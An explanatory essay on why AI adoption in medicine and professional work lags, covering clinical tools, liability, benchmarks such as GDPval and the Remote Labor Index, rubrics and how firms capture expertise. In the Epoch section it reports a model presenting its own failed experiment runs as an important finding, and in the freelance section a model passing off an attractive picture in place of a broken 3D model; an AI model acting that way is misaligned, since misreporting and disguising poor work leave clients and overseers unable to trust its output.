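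Clinicians' use of such tools can rise or fall after they are introduced. In 2024, use of an earlier version of the Kenyan tool rose from about 30–50% of consultations to more than 60% at seven of the 16 clinics within three months (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). In a hospital emergency department, use of a language model fell steadily over four weeks, although it seemed safe (*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*). How a tool fits the working day seems to matter. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found clearer benefits from systems built into the routine than from passive alerts. With one such built-in system for pneumonia, patients had 38% lower odds of dying within 30 days.

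Google has begun letting its chatbot AMIE talk to patients directly. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors who watched every conversation never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, 98 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true rate of such stops as high as about one in 33. The study had no comparison group.

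### Payment, blame and permission

Medicare and Medicaid, the big American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, so hospitals would still need radiologists even if software read every scan perfectly.

Legal risk has the same effect. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so are more likely to lose malpractice suits. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% held the radiologist liable when no AI was involved, compared with 73% when AI had spotted the bleed. Radiologists can lower that risk by agreeing with the software, but then they add little to its judgement. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI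 will reshape radiology* that AI makes some mistakes no human would, so somebody has to check decisions that are nearly always right.

IDx-DR avoided most of these obstacles but was still little used. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to examine eye photographs for diabetic eye disease and give a result without a doctor reading the image. In its main trial, with 900 patients, it caught 87% of those with disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without. The maker accepts liability for its errors, and since 2021 American insurers have had a billing code for such exams. Yet Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye exams in a large national database up to mid-2023. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have their eyes checked every year or two, so use was very low even if the database missed nine claims in ten.

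So permission, a payment code and clarity about liability were not enough to bring wide use. The level of payment may still matter. A clinic that earns $45 an exam and pays $15,000 for a camera needs about 333 exams to cover the camera, before it pays anyone to use it. Spending on the camera and staff is a small example of complementary investment, and the claims data can't be used to separate the effect of these costs from that of doctors' distrust or patients' reluctance.

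AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, needed almost none of this. The doctor signs the notes as before, and no insurer has to change a rule. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, offered one to doctors across its 40 hospitals in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Scribes have spread despite their errors. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) describes a randomised comparison of two scribes. Doctors reported somewhat less burnout, but the time savings were mixed and both products still made clinically significant errors.

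The evidence from radiology can't show which obstacle matters most, because narrow tools, Medicare's rule, legal risk and rising demand all affected the same hospitals in the same decade. Sweden has no Medicare, and its radiologists still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. But the trial had no group in which AI read alone, so it can't show whether a radiologist was necessary.

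## Professional work: where experts find fault, and how firms supply what is missing

Office work has few of the barriers that slow AI in medicine. A market report needs no billing code, and no rule stops a client from accepting a floor plan that an AI system drew. If professionals still send such work back, the fault probably lies in the work itself. Researchers have therefore asked experienced practitioners to compare AI output with their colleagues' work, and firms have tried to supply what the practitioners find missing.

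### Quotes, reports and spreadsheets

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations that involve much computer work, from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Practitioners wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. OpenAI has published 220 of them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a customer. The model gets the request and a price list, and has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet.

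The graders had at least four years' experience in their occupations. They compared a person's work with a model's without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. The top score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard, which covers only the 220 public tasks, is 79.9%, though that score may not be comparable with OpenAI's own results.

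When graders preferred the human version in the first round, it was usually because the model had not followed the instructions, and less often because of bad formatting or factual errors. Models also did much worse when the instructions left out context. In a real office, somebody has to work out what the customer wants and which price list applies. The people who wrote the GDPval tasks had already done that, and the graders supplied the expertise needed to judge the result. A score of 74% therefore measures how well the model does a task that experts have already defined and will check.

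### Projects that clients had paid for

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test from work that freelancers had already sold. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, each with a brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. One required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another required a new arrangement of *Singing in the Rain*. On average, the projects took people 29 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

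Graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly all the AI work was bad enough to reject.

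The best agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, had earlier reported 16.1%, when US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 projects. The 15.8% figure equals 38 successes in 240 projects, so the graders presumably finished the rest.

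Some of the rise came from a better set-up. In 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work before submission. The original agents had an hour and far less software.

Even a 15.8% success rate doesn't yet make Fable 5 a bargain for a client. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If the successes are spread evenly across cheap and expensive projects, the client saves an average of about $100 per project in freelancer fees. But the test allowed up to $150 of computing per project, and the client would also have to check the result. Trying the model first saves money only if the client can guess which projects suit it, or if the computing costs well under the limit.

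Most of the faults were ones a trained eye would catch. In the 2025 tests, graders attributed 45.6% of the failures to work below professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. The 2026 examples are closer to passing. For an engagement ring redesign, Fable 5 made an attractive picture, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture because its 3D model was a set of misshapen blocks. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem until a builder asked for the model.

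### Epoch marks its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies a more demanding standard by asking whether it would accept the work from an employee. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart, drafting a short report and planning a research project. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

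In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that this does not mean the models can do 65% of the job, because every piece would have gone back to an employee for changes and the models may have met mainly the easy criteria.

Some of the faults show a lack of judgement more than a lack of skill. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple one.

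Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November and that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On the research tasks, the graders complained that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants them to check their own work.

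Epoch is one small organisation whose staff set the standard for their own jobs, so its graders may be stricter than most clients. But it gives models work when they are good enough at it. It dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that task.

### How one model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons and completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. In both, expert graders compared the model's work with a professional's, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks and the question the graders answered.

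| Test | Work | What the graders decide | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly text, spreadsheets and slides | Which version is better, or a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly images, 3D models, video and audio | Whether a client would accept the AI's version | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch's tasks | Charts, short reports, data tools and research plans | How many of an employee's criteria the work meets | 82% (November 2026) |

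The freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but that can't explain much of the gap. If each quarter of a project were as hard as a whole GDPval task, a model that succeeded on 71% of tasks would complete about 25% of the projects, ten times the actual rate. The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, whereas in METR's tests they did worse on longer software tasks. The models also failed at some jobs that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music.

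The type of output matters more. Brand and Burnham point to the agents' general weakness in work with images and sound. The agents also worked on a Linux computer, so they couldn't run programs such as Photoshop and had to use less capable free ones.

GDPval graders compare a model's work with a human's, so if the human memo is worse, a grader can prefer a model's memo that she would still send back. Brand and Burnham also wonder how much the graders judge as a paying customer would, and how much they rely on superficial features.

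Models can still score low when the work consists of text and spreadsheets, however. Artificial Analysis built a test called AA-Briefcase from projects that would take people weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts to search. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of 50 tax assignments, the best model passed in 10.8% of attempts, where passing meant meeting 95% of the criteria. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include 1,749 legal tasks written by lawyers, on which the top score is 27.4%.

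Such scores fall sharply if a task passes only when every criterion is met. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 84% of the time will meet all 20 on only about 3% of tasks, if its errors are independent. Requiring every criterion may be the right way to mark a tax return, where one wrong figure makes the return incorrect, but it is less appropriate for a first draft that a colleague will edit. Surge and Mercor also sell expert-made data to AI developers, so they benefit when tests show that models need more expertise.

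The choice of fields can change which model comes first. The newsletter SemiAnalysis runs its own test, GDPx, which focuses on work such as chip design and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because much of that work isn't valuable enough to justify paying for the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although it was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch's results.

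### Four ways to put expertise into a system

The easiest way for a firm to supply missing expertise is to write it into the model's instructions. The insurer's claims manager could add, "If the damage happened after 1 March, use the new policy wording." The model reads this every time it handles a claim, and the manager can change it quickly. If the instructions grow too long, the firm can move them into documents that the system searches. Neither method changes the model, so both work only if somebody knows what to write.

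*Rubrics* go further because developers can use them to train models on tasks that have no automatic test. A rubric is an expert's list of what a good answer must contain, with points for each item. For a letter refusing an insurance claim, an adjuster might give three points for quoting the right exclusion, three for explaining how to appeal, two for correct dates and two for plain language. The model writes many versions of the letter, and a second model scores them against the rubric. Over thousands of such tasks, training makes the model more likely to write like the high-scoring versions and less likely to write like the low-scoring ones.

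Mercor (2025) describes the careful preparation that its rubric-based benchmark tasks need. Experts estimate how much time their profession spends on each kind of work, write prompts in those proportions, and supply an average of almost six source documents per prompt. Every rubric criterion has to be objective and make sense by itself.

That requirement limits what a rubric can capture. The graders of the freelance projects abandoned their checklists because the items didn't cover everything that makes a design good, and a model trained against a rubric will find any letter that earns ten points but still reads as heartless. The model that does the marking can also be wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human graders on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, because it couldn't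 operate 3D software and so couldn't tell when a picture was fake. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, which may be enough to guide training to some extent.

Firms can also train a model on examples from their best workers. The workers don't have to explain what they do, so the model can learn things that Polanyi thought people couldn't put into words. This works best where the firm already records the work and its results.

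The most expensive method is to station an engineer with the customer. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, popularized this role, called *forward-deployed engineer*, and OpenAI and other AI companies have since hired such engineers. These engineers watch how people do a job, connect the system to the firm's records and rewrite its instructions when it fails. In *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that this is now the hard part, because AI can write much of the code but a business's documents rarely include its informal rules and exceptions. They base this on their own projects, not on measurements, and some of them work for consultancies.

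Whether an engineer is worth the money depends on the task. If one costs the insurer $62,500 for three months, the insurer recovers that in about nine weeks on the letters in the earlier example, where the system saved $7,300 a week. Recovering it takes more than a year on the claims, where adjusters still check everything and the system saves about $1,000 a week.

### What AI developers pay for

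There is now a large market for rubrics and examples. In October 2025, investors valued Mercor, which recruits professionals to write them for AI developers, at $10 billion. TechCrunch reported that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $85 an hour on average, or more than $1.5 million a day in total. That comes to about 17,600 hours a day, or 35 minutes per contractor, so for most of them this must be occasional work. If a task and its rubric take five hours to write, those hours would produce about 3,500 new tasks a day.

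Some specialists earn more. That same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write prompts. Existing work can be much cheaper to buy. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per sample of past work, though clients had paid an average of $633 for the projects used in the test.

These purchases address part of Patel's complaint that most small tasks don't justify their own training run. An AI developer can afford $425 for a rubric on valuing a company because thousands of customers need that skill, but it has no reason to buy the facts about one insurer's local builders. So the market will probably improve models at the knowledge and skills shared across a profession, leaving each firm to supply what is specific to its own work.

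Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their past and present jobs, with confidential details removed. A professional who does this may be selling an employer's knowledge along with her own.

### Novices with the best agents' answers

The best evidence that examples from top workers can help comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered questions by online chat for a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with similar agents who did not have it yet.

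The assistant used a language model of the GPT-3 generation that its developers had trained further on the company's own conversations. They labelled conversations by outcome and by whether a top-performing agent had handled them, and trained the model to favour replies like those of the top agents. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, change or ignore.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained about twice that, and agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most experienced got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little, perhaps because they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written.

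Two other results suggest that the assistant passed on skill. Weaker agents began to write more like the strong ones, and they kept some of their gains during assistant outages. But no group in the study used an ordinary language model, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the top agents' examples. A person also remained in every conversation, so the study shows that recorded expertise can improve a novice's work, which is easier than replacing an expert's.

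### Two interviews at Siemens

A smaller experiment did compare systems with and without experts' rules. Siemens makes software that helps engineers explore thousands of possible designs for, say, a car battery, but many engineers have trouble making useful charts of the results. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) interviewed two specialists, one in the software and one in chart design, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

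The specialists' rules were simple. One was to check, before analysing anything, whether the search for a better design had *converged*, meaning that further runs no longer improved the result. Another was to draw converged quantities with a solid line and others with a dashed line. A third was to put no more than two quantities on a chart that shows progress over time. The researchers turned some rules into code and put others into the model's instructions.

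Twelve people rated charts from this system and from a baseline in five scenarios, giving each a score from 0 to 3. The baseline used a language model that could look up manuals and code examples but had none of the rules. It averaged 0.85, compared with 2.60 for the system with the rules, though the code from both ran every time. In two scenarios the baseline put 14 quantities on one chart, with a scale so wide that the lines were unreadable.

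Two interviews supplied much of what the documents alone had not. MYCIN's builders had spent years extracting if-then rules from doctors, but a modern model can already draw a chart, so the specialists only had to correct what it got wrong.

The study is limited because it covers five pairs of charts, only about three of the raters had worked in simulation, and several of the researchers work for Siemens. The results also varied by scenario, with scores of 2.00 and 1.17 where the rules helped least. The researchers say that their system's chart in that scenario was less insightful than a human expert's about which designs to show, and that in another scenario the system missed an unusual design that the expert had highlighted. In both cases the system had to notice what was interesting in the data, and the specialists hadn't given it a rule for that.

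### What still stops an agent

Even firms with expertise have trouble getting it to an agent. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies used only assistants in routine work, four let agents do limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. At four companies, agents could do more in experiments than the company allowed in production.

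Interviewees described four obstacles. Knowledge was scattered across documents that different teams maintained. Models had little information about the company's own programming languages and equipment. Confidentiality rules barred the company from sending some data to the strongest models, which run on outside computers. Agents could give different results each time, so nobody could certify their behaviour. One interviewee thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information".

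Retrieval helped only partly. At one company, searching the documents worked for direct questions but not for questions that involved requirements, regulations and code together. Another company added internal documents to its store, then had to keep updating the store because the code changed constantly, as DEC had to keep updating XCON's rules.

The last obstacle is human review, which better information would not remove. A person has to read the work when tests can't show whether it does what its users intended, and one safety-regulated company required two reviewers. Reading takes longer as agents produce more, as it did for the programmers whose output doubled.

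The people interviewed came from the researchers' own networks and mostly work for large companies, and two of the three researchers also took part in the Siemens study. But the obstacles match the faults in the graded tests fairly well. Agents that lack context produce plausible work that doesn't fit the situation, and someone who has the context must catch the problem.

### Getting experts to talk

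Firms first have to get help from experts, who often work in other departments and have no duty to give it. For *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Devesh Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed a team of AI developers at a multinational fashion company for four years. The developers needed help from people such as store managers, finance managers and the staff who decide which shops get which goods, but couldn't order them to help. Only one of the team's two projects got the expertise it needed.

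The Stanford researchers trace the difference to three conditions. It was clear who was responsible for the task, so the developers knew whom to ask. The task was central to those people's jobs, so they knew it well. And they all did it in much the same way, so a few of them could speak for the rest. When many people do a task on the side, each in their own way, a handful of interviews isn't enough to collect their expertise.

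The same developers worked on both projects, so a difference in their skill can't easily explain the outcome. But two cases can't show which condition mattered most. All three would probably favour the insurer's claims system, since reading claims is an adjuster's main work. They would not favour a system for spotting fraud if adjusters, accountants and lawyers each notice different signs of it.

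Devesh Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experts may also withhold or obscure what they know if they fear that a system could learn their job and take it. But Mercor has 30,000 contractors, which suggests that many professionals will sell their knowledge anyway.

Experts who refuse to share what they know should slow general AI models very little, but slow firms' own systems a good deal more. Suppose a country has 10,000 claims adjusters and an AI developer needs 50 of them to write rubrics. If 99% refuse on principle, the remaining 100 are still enough, and those who refuse lose income without protecting their jobs. Inside a firm, however, one person may be the only one who knows how a process works, and a project can stop if she won't explain it.

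Firms that record all their employees' work can collect examples of expertise without asking the experts for them. The software company in the customer-support study took its examples from ordinary chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the best agents received no extra pay for them. This may work only for a while, because agents who get nothing for their good answers, and see novices catch up by using them, have less reason to invent new ones.

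A firm can also change what its experts stand to lose. At the Fremont car plant, workers wrote and improved the instructions for their own jobs, which is much like writing rubrics. Paul Adler (1993), in *Time-and-Motion Regained*, attributes their willingness partly to the union contract's promise to avoid layoffs. When sales fell in 1988 and the plant ran at less than 60% of capacity, it kept everyone on and used the time for training and repairs. An insurer could make its adjusters the same promise, but it would be harder to keep if the insurer had bought the system to employ fewer of them.
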